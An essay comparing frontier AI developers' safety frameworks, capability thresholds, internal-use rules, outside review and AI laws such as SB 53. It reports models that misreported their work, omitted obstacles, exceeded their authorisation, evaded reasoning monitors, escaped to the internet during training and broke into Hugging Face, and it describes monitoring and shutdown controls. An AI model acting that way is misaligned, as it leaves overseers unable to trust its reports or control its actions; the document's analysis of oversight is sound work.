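| 3 September | System card | Alignment tests that a model must pass before staff use it, and a period of restricted use inside the company |

These measures are substantial. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring alone adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. The 30-minute rule is especially useful because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure.

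OpenAI paused some work on Astra, but work that met the new controls continued, including some training. It is unclear whether this counts as halting development. If the framework required a complete stop, OpenAI did not meet that requirement.

OpenAI has two possible defences. The first is that the requirement had not taken effect, because the company did not conclude that Astra was Critical until 1 September. This fits version 2, which links the extra duties to a model that "reaches" the threshold. But OpenAI decides when to conclude that a model has reached it. In this case, it announced a finding that could have required a halt only when it already believed that the safeguards were sufficient. A less careful company could use the same reading to avoid halting at all, by gathering evidence until it was ready to release.

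The second defence is that OpenAI specified its safeguards on the same day that it raised the possibility of Critical capability, so it had nothing to wait for. Whether this holds depends on how much detail "specified" requires. On 7 August OpenAI listed kinds of control but not how strong they must be. Restricting a model's network access, for example, could mean blocking a few websites or cutting it off from the internet entirely. OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August, but it did not publish what Critical safeguards had to achieve until 1 September, four days after it restarted its largest run. It may have had a fuller standard internally, and the requirement to specify safeguards did not clearly oblige it to publish them.

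OpenAI seems to have acted in the spirit of the requirement. It accepted real delays, added controls before it was sure they were necessary, and told the public about the problem early. But it met the exact wording only on a lenient reading, and the standard it published on 1 September is no more precise than "sufficiently minimize". That standard requires safeguards to "robustly prevent" misuse and "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions.

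### Anthropic's and Google's restricted releases

In April, Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could complete a simulated attack on a company network. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reports that only approved organisations could use it.

In June, Anthropic split its strongest models into two lines. It released Claude Fable 5 for general use and continued to restrict the Mythos line, which now included Mythos 5. Axios describes Fable 5 as a safer version of Mythos and quotes Dianne Penn, an Anthropic head of product management, as saying the company was being "deliberately more conservative". OpenAI did something similar with a single model by giving different users different levels of access.

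Anthropic had no cyber threshold, but its release decision was more restrictive than the one OpenAI later made for Astra, which OpenAI's framework placed at the highest level. A developer can therefore release a model cautiously without a threshold, and having one doesn't guarantee a narrow release.

However, the two decisions are not a fair test of the frameworks, because OpenAI made its choice five months later, when it had newer safeguards and other companies also had very capable cyber models.

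A threshold made OpenAI's decision easier to examine. OpenAI had to name the level, explain why Astra met it and account for the work it paused. Outsiders could compare each step with a text from April 2025, but they had no such text to check Anthropic's decision about Mythos against.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access. Google's safety framework includes a Critical Capability Level for cyber, but a restricted launch is not by itself evidence that a model has reached that level, because a company can also limit early access for other reasons.

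OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now offer some cyber capabilities only to people they have vetted. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* compares OpenAI's Daybreak with Anthropic's Glasswing and with Google's programme for a model called Flash Cyber. The analyst firm concludes that the developers deliberately keep what businesses can buy off the shelf a step behind what they know their models can do. The companies' practices have become more alike than their written thresholds, probably because all three companies face the same problem of helping defenders without helping attackers.

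### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after the first Astra came out, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking with the user.

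Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also quotes her on a trade-off between staying within scope and "laziness". A model that stops at every obstacle is safe but not very useful, while one that never gives up may bypass an obstacle that somebody put there on purpose. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily than earlier models, which may partly explain why it overstepped.

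Jain's explanation concerned the model's behavior, not a capability threshold. The two are connected, because a tendency to exceed instructions is much more dangerous in a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws. Still, a company that looked only at capabilities could have released GPT-6.1 Astra with the same safeguards as its predecessor. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will delay a valuable product because of its own tests.

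A later release makes it harder to tell how much misreporting OpenAI will accept in the models it releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, with the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), both models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they met when they report on their work. That resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may well be milder in the new models than in GPT-6.1 Astra, and they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. But outsiders would need results for all three models on the same test to compare how much they misreport.

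The new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, are both Critical in cybersecurity. On a set of recent browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts and GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5 per cent, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was offering Sol within 11 weeks of first designating a model Critical, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls it the company's "go-to model for everyday work".

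OpenAI tightened the default cyber restrictions at the same time. It acknowledges that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work, and that some legitimate researchers will lose help they had before. After early tests showed that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also changed which requests they refuse.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, thezvi credits OpenAI for reporting such setbacks plainly but doubts that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when they mattered most. The strongest reason for doubt is that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. OpenAI had said in September that it took this trend seriously, but the trend continued in the next Astra model it released.

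### The review stages OpenAI described in November

On 18 November, a day after the GPT-6.2 system card appeared, OpenAI explained how it now manages risk from training to release. Staff first train and test a model in sandboxes (research), then employees use it for practical work (internal deployment), and finally customers get it (external deployment). The model must pass a safety review before moving to each new stage.

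OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage. During training, it does not know how well a model will behave, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the system. When employees then use the model, it has more freedom, including access to the internet, internal messages and the company's code, so its alignment matters more.

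One reason for these precautions is an incident on 20 September, when a model in training used a network configuration flaw to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). It has since built a system called Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Control Room is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a project's researchers have not built their own way to stop the model.

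These reviews fill a gap in the High threshold, where most safeguards against misuse apply only at release. They also give OpenAI a reason to stop a model whose behaviour has worsened but whose capabilities have not changed. OpenAI cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

A model withheld from customers may still be in the earlier stages of release, though. ITPro reports that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally. Jain said that development had to be safe inside the company too, but described the bar for release to users as "extremely high". A lower bar for internal use is reasonable for most faults, since employees know the model is unfinished and can watch it closely, but it is harder to defend for a model that exceeds its authorisation and has strong cyber skills.

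## How do the frameworks differ in what a threshold triggers?

When a model crosses an upper threshold, OpenAI may have to halt its development, Google has to justify releasing it, and Anthropic applies safeguards from its own plan. The three companies respond in much the same way to a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. They differ more over stronger models and over models that only their employees use.

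*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve developers with published frameworks, including Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The table below compares OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The security levels in the table come from RAND, which grades protection against theft of model weights by how capable an attacker it should stop. Google's "2+" is RAND's level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded criminal groups.

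| Developer | Domains with thresholds | Required before release | Required during development or internal use | Weight security | Who may see the evidence | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry; cyber; AI self-improvement | High in biology or cyber: safeguards against misuse | High in cyber: safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. Critical: halt until safeguards are specified | A list of controls at High; a stricter standard at Critical | The public, in summary; staff on request; outside experts if OpenAI chooses | Releasing weights can require a new assessment |
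| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned systems; automated research | CB-1: ASL-3 protections. CB-2: protections at least as strong, for more uses | Published analysis if an internal model poses much greater misalignment or research risks | ASL-3 controls; recommends about level 4 for CB-2 but does not promise it | The public, with redactions; at least 200 staff in full; outside reviewers in some cases | No separate rule |
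| Google | CBRN; cyber; manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Safeguards and a risk assessment, plus a safety case at a Critical Capability Level | Misuse: weight security only. AI research and misalignment: safeguards for high-risk internal use | Level 2+ for misuse; 3 or 4 for AI research | Internal reviewers; governments in some cases; outside experts where Google sees fit | Google can accept weaker weight security if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks |
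| Meta | Chemistry and biology; cyber; loss of control | Measures that depend on the assigned risk level | Safeguards if the model would substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Depends on the assigned risk level | The public, with redactions; authorities may get a summary on internal use | Meta updates its published report if a closed model becomes open |

### Stop work, add safeguards or assess the risk

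OpenAI must halt development when a model reaches the Critical level in any of its three domains. In AI self-improvement, a model could reach Critical by letting OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. The halt could be brief, since OpenAI can end it by specifying the safeguards, but the company must also have sufficient safeguards in place while development continues. It requires extra safeguards during development even for a model it only forecasts will reach Critical.

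Reaching OpenAI's High level never stops development, and the safeguards it requires depend on the domain. A model is High in self-improvement if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineering assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024. For such a model, the framework's table of thresholds requires only security controls, not the safeguards against misuse that it requires in biology and cyber.

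For each threshold, Anthropic sets out a plan of its own that it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry that it says it cannot commit to following alone. Before February 2026, the company had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what others did.

Anthropic publishes its recommendations alongside its own plan, so readers can see that the gap between them is largest for the most dangerous models. For a model that crosses CB-2, Anthropic recommends safeguards strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak it reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. In its own plan, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats early. Anthropic could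 therefore carry out its whole plan and still not do what it thinks safety requires.

Google bases its decisions mainly on an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards. At the lower, tracked level for CBRN weapons, it applies safeguards and checks whether they have made the risk acceptable. At a Critical Capability Level, it must also prepare a safety case, and an internal body must accept the result before release. Reaching either level does not in itself stop development.

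Google's early-warning system also gives the company some discretion. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google finds that the model is still far from the Critical Capability Level and poses an acceptable risk, the company may raise the alert threshold. That is sensible when a test was too easy. But if Google did this several times in a row, outsiders would need to see its reasons to know whether the tests had been wrong or the company had become more tolerant of risk.

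Meta rates a model as critical, high, or moderate or lower before applying safeguards, and the rating determines which measures the model needs. If a model would substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario, Meta intends to develop or deploy it only once safeguards are "defined, implemented, and validated". This is stricter in one respect than OpenAI's rule for ending a halt, which requires safeguards to be specified but not built or tested.

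Other developers' 2025 frameworks cover a similar range. Under Microsoft's February 2025 framework, the company must pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. Under Amazon's framework from the same month, the company must withhold a model that crosses a threshold until it has appropriate safeguards, but this requirement applies only to deployment, not training.

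In August 2025, xAI instead chose a numerical limit, under which it would release a system only if it answered fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted requests. A number is easier to check than "sufficiently minimize", but a dangerous model could pass this test just by refusing the requests. OpenAI dropped a similar method because of this weakness.

METR's list includes developers from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates but none from mainland China. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a research institute, published the best-known Chinese framework in July 2025 with the safety organisation Concordia AI. The framework sorts models into three zones. Models in the green zone can be released routinely, those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and those in the red zone require a suspension of development, deployment or both. When the laboratory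 tested recent models that year, it placed all of them in the green or yellow zone.

Requiring a developer to add safeguards is enough when it knows which safeguards work. The case for halting training is strongest when the developer doesn't know, because further training would increase the danger without making it easier to control.

### What applies inside the company

The frameworks differ a great deal in how much they require before a model's release. Rules that apply only at release could not have prevented OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026, because the break-in happened during internal tests.

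For misuse, Google requires safeguards on the model's behaviour only when it releases the model outside the company. It considers background checks and access limits enough to address misuse by employees. This reasoning is more convincing for biology than for cyber, where the model itself might act harmfully.

Google addresses that danger through its Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level if Google cannot rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. Google then periodically reassesses the risk, including from internal use, and if it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds measures such as monitoring the model's reasoning. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this arguably the most important of the new levels to get right, but describes the definition as vague and raises the question of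 which tests Google would use.

Anthropic must include an internal model in its regular Risk Reports if the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than Anthropic has reported before. At a minimum, this covers any model that does large-scale research entirely on its own. Anthropic would not have to include an internal model that was unusually good at hacking but posed neither of those risks.

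Meta regularly assesses the catastrophic risk from its own use of frontier models and sends summaries to the relevant authorities "as appropriate". It also makes a preliminary assessment before it tests a more capable model on a small share of its users, which could still be a large number of people.

OpenAI has a clear rule for large-scale internal use of High cyber models, but it says its separate legal framework covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around oversight.

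I think the companies should make their internal rules strictest for cyber and automated research. Employees give models access to code, data and other systems long before customers can use the models. Cyber and automated research are the two areas in which a model could do serious damage with that access alone.

### Who can check the evidence

Anthropic makes the most specific promises about access to its evidence. It discloses where it has removed material from its published Risk Reports. At least 200 employees see the full versions, so they can object if the public version leaves out something important.

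Anthropic must commission an outside review only if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Crossing CB-2 would not by itself require a review, although the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. They receive a nearly complete report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

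OpenAI publishes the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for releasing a model, but may summarise or redact them. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. If OpenAI decides that a model needs deeper testing, it will work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible", so a lack of suitable evaluators need not delay a release.

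Google aims to inform governments if a model has reached a Critical Capability Level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. Because the risk must be "unmitigated", Google has no reason under this provision to tell a government that a model reached the level if it concludes that its safeguards work. The government would then have no chance to question that conclusion. The review of version 3.1 also objects that the framework doesn't identify who can block a release or explain what happens when internal teams disagree.

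Meta publishes a preparedness report with each frontier release that covers, among other things, how much time and effort went into eliciting the model's capabilities. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), safeguards reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels for release in Meta AI, the company's assistant. That conclusion depends on the product, and Meta would have to update the report if it released the model's weights.

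### One model at three developers

Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have a partly trained model with Astra's cyber skills. Early tests suggest the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. It gives no unusual help with biology and cannot automate AI research.

OpenAI would have to treat the model as possibly Critical. If it concluded that the model had crossed that threshold, it would have to stop development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google would probably find that the model had reached an alert threshold, and perhaps the Critical Capability Level for cyber. It could continue training if it protected the weights to level 2+ or judged its existing security adequate. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so its policy would not require it to do anything at this point, although it could choose to pause.

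The companies then want their employees to use the model for programming. OpenAI would need safeguards against the model acting harmfully by itself. At Google, the cyber level would not require restrictions on the model's behaviour, but the stealth level might. Anthropic would have to consider whether the model had enough access and autonomy to carry out catastrophic sabotage. If it found that this risk was significantly greater than for earlier models, it would have 30 days to publish an analysis.

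Before release, OpenAI would need strong safeguards against misuse and misalignment. Google would have to write a safety case, in which it could argue that a small release to selected users posed less risk than a public one. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, but it might still release the model only to approved organisations, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview.

All three companies could therefore end up with similar restricted releases, but only OpenAI's framework could have required the company to stop training before release. If the model's dangerous skill were instead helping novices make a known pathogen, all three would add safeguards against misuse and protect the weights, and none would have to stop training.

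### How outside groups have graded the frameworks

METR compares the texts of the frameworks to find shared elements, such as thresholds at which a capability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. It does not score the frameworks. The comparison helps show what companies have promised, but two frameworks can share an element even if one defines it precisely and the other barely mentions it.

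In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute graded seven companies on 33 indicators in six areas. Safety frameworks were only one of those areas. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Meta and xAI each received a D, and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek each received an F. By December, the institute had raised OpenAI to a C+ and Google DeepMind to a C.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how companies manage risk. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. In a fuller study that December, its researchers assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Developers could improve a great deal by copying one another, since a company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have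 scored 52 per cent.

The SaferAI researchers found that companies generally did not set numerical limits on acceptable risk or specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. Not specifying those capabilities makes it harder to predict from a framework when a company would stop work. Anthropic and Google would probably reply that nobody can yet specify such details well. Both say they may decide on the right safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold.

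Both graders put Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, but the institute ranked Google clearly above Meta, while SaferAI put Meta two points above Google. The institute also graded matters outside the frameworks, such as harm from current products and how much information companies share.

Graders who agree on every score can still rank companies differently if they weight the categories differently. Suppose one developer scores 40 for its thresholds and 10 for its governance, and another scores 20 and 28. With equal weights, the first developer ranks higher, by 25 to 24. If governance counts twice as much as thresholds, the second ranks higher, by about 25 to 20. A two-point difference between companies therefore doesn't mean much.

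The grades from 2025 are also out of date. METR compared version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 of Google's framework and Meta's original framework, and all three companies have since replaced those texts. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the company's new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous", but that is Meta's own assessment. A revised framework can also score better in some areas and worse in others. Anthropic, for example, has added regular Risk Reports since 2025 but no longer promises to meet its safety standard regardless of what competitors do.

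A safety framework's grade is weak evidence of how the company will behave. Anthropic would lose marks for having no cyber threshold, yet it restricted Mythos Preview more tightly than OpenAI later restricted Astra. A grader also could not have told from OpenAI's promise to halt development that some work on Astra would continue. To judge conduct, graders would have to compare each promise with dated records of what the company did, including its decisions about models it never released.

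## What holds a developer to its own thresholds?

A developer can rewrite its safety framework at any time, and OpenAI and Anthropic have allowed themselves to do less if their competitors do less. Since 1 January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the developers still decide what the framework contains. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine some of its safety work, and California sued the company over how it develops and tests its models.

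### When a competitor goes ahead

OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company relax its safeguards after confirming that a rival has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do this only if overall risk does not meaningfully rise, it publicly acknowledges the change, and it remains more protective than the rival.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 per cent of attempts to get help with a known pathogen, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 20 per cent (both figures are invented). OpenAI could let its own rate fall to 25 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this. Weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add little risk if all attackers had moved to the rival's model, but would add more if many still used only ChatGPT. OpenAI would therefore have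 to estimate how attackers choose between models, which is hard.

It is also hard to confirm what the rival has done. Anyone can test whether a released model answers dangerous questions, but outsiders can't see how closely the developer monitors its users or how quickly it bans them. A company that wanted to relax its safeguards might assume protections it couldn't see didn't exist. Public acknowledgement would at least give the rival a chance to correct the mistake.

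### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic made a broader change in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The company had previously promised to pause if it lacked the safeguards its policy required. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

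If a model crossed a threshold and the right safeguards would take four months to build, the old policy would have required Anthropic to wait. Under version 3.0, it could go ahead if a rival were only a month behind. If Anthropic were a year ahead, it would have much less reason to go ahead, since it could wait four months and still be first. The promise to delay is therefore weakest when several companies are close together, which is also when each is under the most pressure to hurry.

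Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Its goals include finding a better way to attack the company's own systems than its bug bounty, which has had hundreds of participants. Anthropic calls these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades its own progress towards them. Its Risk Reports must address any gap between its current protections and its recommendations, but the company doesn't have to stop work while a gap remains.

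### The collective-action argument

Anthropic based the change on what had happened since it published its first policy in 2023. It believes that the policy led its own staff to build better safeguards and encouraged other companies to adopt similar policies, as it had hoped. It had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. This didn't happen, partly because the tests could rarely show that a model had definitely crossed one, and partly because US politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

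A company may be unable to build the strongest safeguards without government help. Anthropic gives the example of RAND's highest security level, which is meant to protect model weights against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND judged this level "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. A company that had promised such security would have to stop indefinitely, break its promise, or define the requirement loosely enough to meet it. Anthropic says it considered the last option and rejected it because it would have undermined the policy's intent.

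Even where a company could wait, waiting alone may achieve little. Suppose, using invented figures, that two developers each have a model ready and a six-month delay would cost either of them $10 billion. If both release now, there is a 4 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $1 trillion. If one waits, its customers switch to the other, and the chance falls only to 3.5 per cent. If both wait and use the time to build safeguards, it falls to 1 per cent.

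| Who waits | Cost of waiting | Expected harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Both developers | $20 billion | $30 billion |

Waiting is worthwhile if two competing developers both do it, but not if only one does. A developer also bears all the losses from its own delay, while most of the benefit goes to other people. If the more careful developer waits alone, the less careful one gains customers, money and influence over future rules, which could even increase the risk.

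OpenAI made a similar argument on 1 December. According to InfoCom, the company said that suspending training and testing of its most capable models had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had done so without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI wants common standards so that companies that take more precautions don't fall behind.

Developers would need to measure their models in the same way to apply common limits. OpenAI proposes using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, along with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published figures for its own models, but it calculated them on internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Because perplexity is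 a general measure, a company would still need separate tests to find out whether a model could help make a pathogen.

### Do commitments loosen when they begin to bind?

Critics can point to the timing of the changes. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause after some of its models had, in its words, "clearly *approached*" its thresholds. It reworded CB-2 a few weeks before deciding that Mythos 5 fell below it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, and the company released Astra before publishing the revision. A commitment is easy to keep until a model comes near the threshold, which is when keeping it matters most.

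A developer can also avoid a commitment without rewriting it, by not concluding that a model has crossed the threshold. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted two watchdogs who thought the models that attacked Hugging Face had already met OpenAI's definition of Critical in cybersecurity. One of them, Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode AI, asked whether OpenAI disputed that designation and whether it would put Critical safeguards in place before continuing. OpenAI first rated a model Critical in cybersecurity in September. That model, Astra, was not involved in the attack.

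The timing alone doesn't prove bad faith, because a company often learns what a requirement involves only when it tries to meet it. Even an honest company would therefore revise its policy most as models approached the thresholds. But a company that was only correcting mistakes should tighten its requirements about as often as it loosened them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done some of each. Anthropic added regular Risk Reports when it dropped the promise to pause, and OpenAI added reviews before internal use. However, most of the additions concern process and disclosure, while the promise Anthropic dropped was about when it would pause.

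The collective-action argument is also weaker for the worst harms, which are the main concern of safety frameworks. If the catastrophe in the example would cost $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion, a developer waiting alone would avoid $50 billion of expected harm at a cost of $10 billion. Companies can also tolerate some delay. OpenAI's pauses are one example, and Anthropic delayed pre-training (the first and longest stage of training) of new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it said was unrelated to any security incident.

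The argument is therefore convincing against a promise to stop indefinitely regardless of what rivals do, but much less so against a delay of a few weeks or months, which these companies have shown they can survive. It also doesn't justify making a company the only judge of whether its rivals have left it no choice.

### Outside review, as promised and as carried out

When Anthropic introduced outside review of its Risk Reports in February, it said that its models did not yet require such a review, but that it was already running pilots.

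In September, Anthropic made a stronger promise, pledging to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that OpenAI linked these agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

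| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests of models late in training |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training |

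This work is useful, but none of the four is responsible for checking whether a model has crossed a biology or cyber threshold. OpenAI still decides that alone.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives each assessor what it needs for a particular evaluation, including source code, unreleased models and conversations with researchers. An employee can also come across problems that nobody thought to investigate. Assessors with access for one agreed task are less likely to do so.

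Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how much independence an assessor has. Six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the missing material affects its conclusions.

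Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These terms make it hard for OpenAI to hide a bad result completely, but readers may have to accept some conclusions without seeing the evidence. The agreements don't appear to give any assessor the power to delay a release.

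### What the laws require

SB 53 puts its strictest duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they define and test their capability thresholds. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow the framework, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

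New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the EU's code of practice describes one way to meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that signs must write a safety framework, define levels of risk based partly on what models can do, and decide in advance which risks it would accept. It must also send the framework and a report on each model to the AI Office.

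| Law | In force | Who sets the thresholds | Outside evaluation | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | The developer | Not required, but the developer must disclose its use | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The developer | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | The developer, subject to questions from the AI Office | Required under the code, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

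All three let developers set their own thresholds. This allows developers to update them quickly as models change, but a developer with vague thresholds can comply more easily than one with precise thresholds. Under SB 53, a developer can also weaken its framework, explain why, and then follow the weaker version.

For a company with $40 billion in yearly revenue, a fine of 3 per cent of revenue would be $1.2 billion, while a fine of $1 million equals about 13 minutes of revenue. In California, a large developer may therefore worry more about the embarrassment of a public case than about the fine.

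Enforcing such laws also takes technical staff. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025).

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity, a level at which its framework requires safeguards against misalignment. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place and had therefore broken both its framework and the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

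OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it also called the wording "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. It had explained this reading in the system card released with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said the model had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that experts including its Safety Advisory Group had confirmed this. It also said it was confident that it complied with SB 53.

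Calvin, of Encode, thought the documents were clear and that OpenAI was claiming ambiguity to avoid admitting that it hadn't followed its plan. The Midas Project argued that even if the text was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The group also doubted that OpenAI could prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had led public rankings for completing tasks independently.

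Both readings are possible, because autonomy is mentioned in the framework's explanation of the danger but not in the requirement itself. The critics' reading fits the text better, because a reader would normally expect an important exception next to the requirement it limits.

OpenAI also used two standards of proof for the same model. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. For autonomy, it admitted that it had no definitive test, but concluded from indirect tests that the safeguards weren't needed. If it had applied the "cannot rule out" standard to autonomy too, it might well have had to add the safeguards.

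OpenAI's interpretation of its framework might count as reasonable and made in good faith, which would help it against a charge of making misleading statements. But SB 53 also requires a company to follow its framework, so a court would still have to decide what OpenAI's framework required.

In February, the attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public ruling has settled the allegation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

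### OpenAI's separate legal framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. OpenAI says this document is its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it keeps for the EU code.

The legal framework covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI no longer tracks in the Preparedness Framework. In biology and cybersecurity, the legal framework's tiers have nearly the same definitions as the Preparedness Framework's levels, so Tier 2 corresponds roughly to High and Tier 3 to Critical.

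The consequences of reaching those levels are much less specific in the legal document.

| Question | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| What must happen when a cyber model reaches the upper level? | OpenAI halts development until it has specified safeguards | OpenAI reduces the risk to an acceptable level, with no separate rule on halting |
| Does a cyber model at the level below need safeguards against misalignment? | Yes, before large-scale internal use | No specific requirement |
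| Can OpenAI relax its safeguards because of a competitor? | Yes, under three conditions | No such provision |

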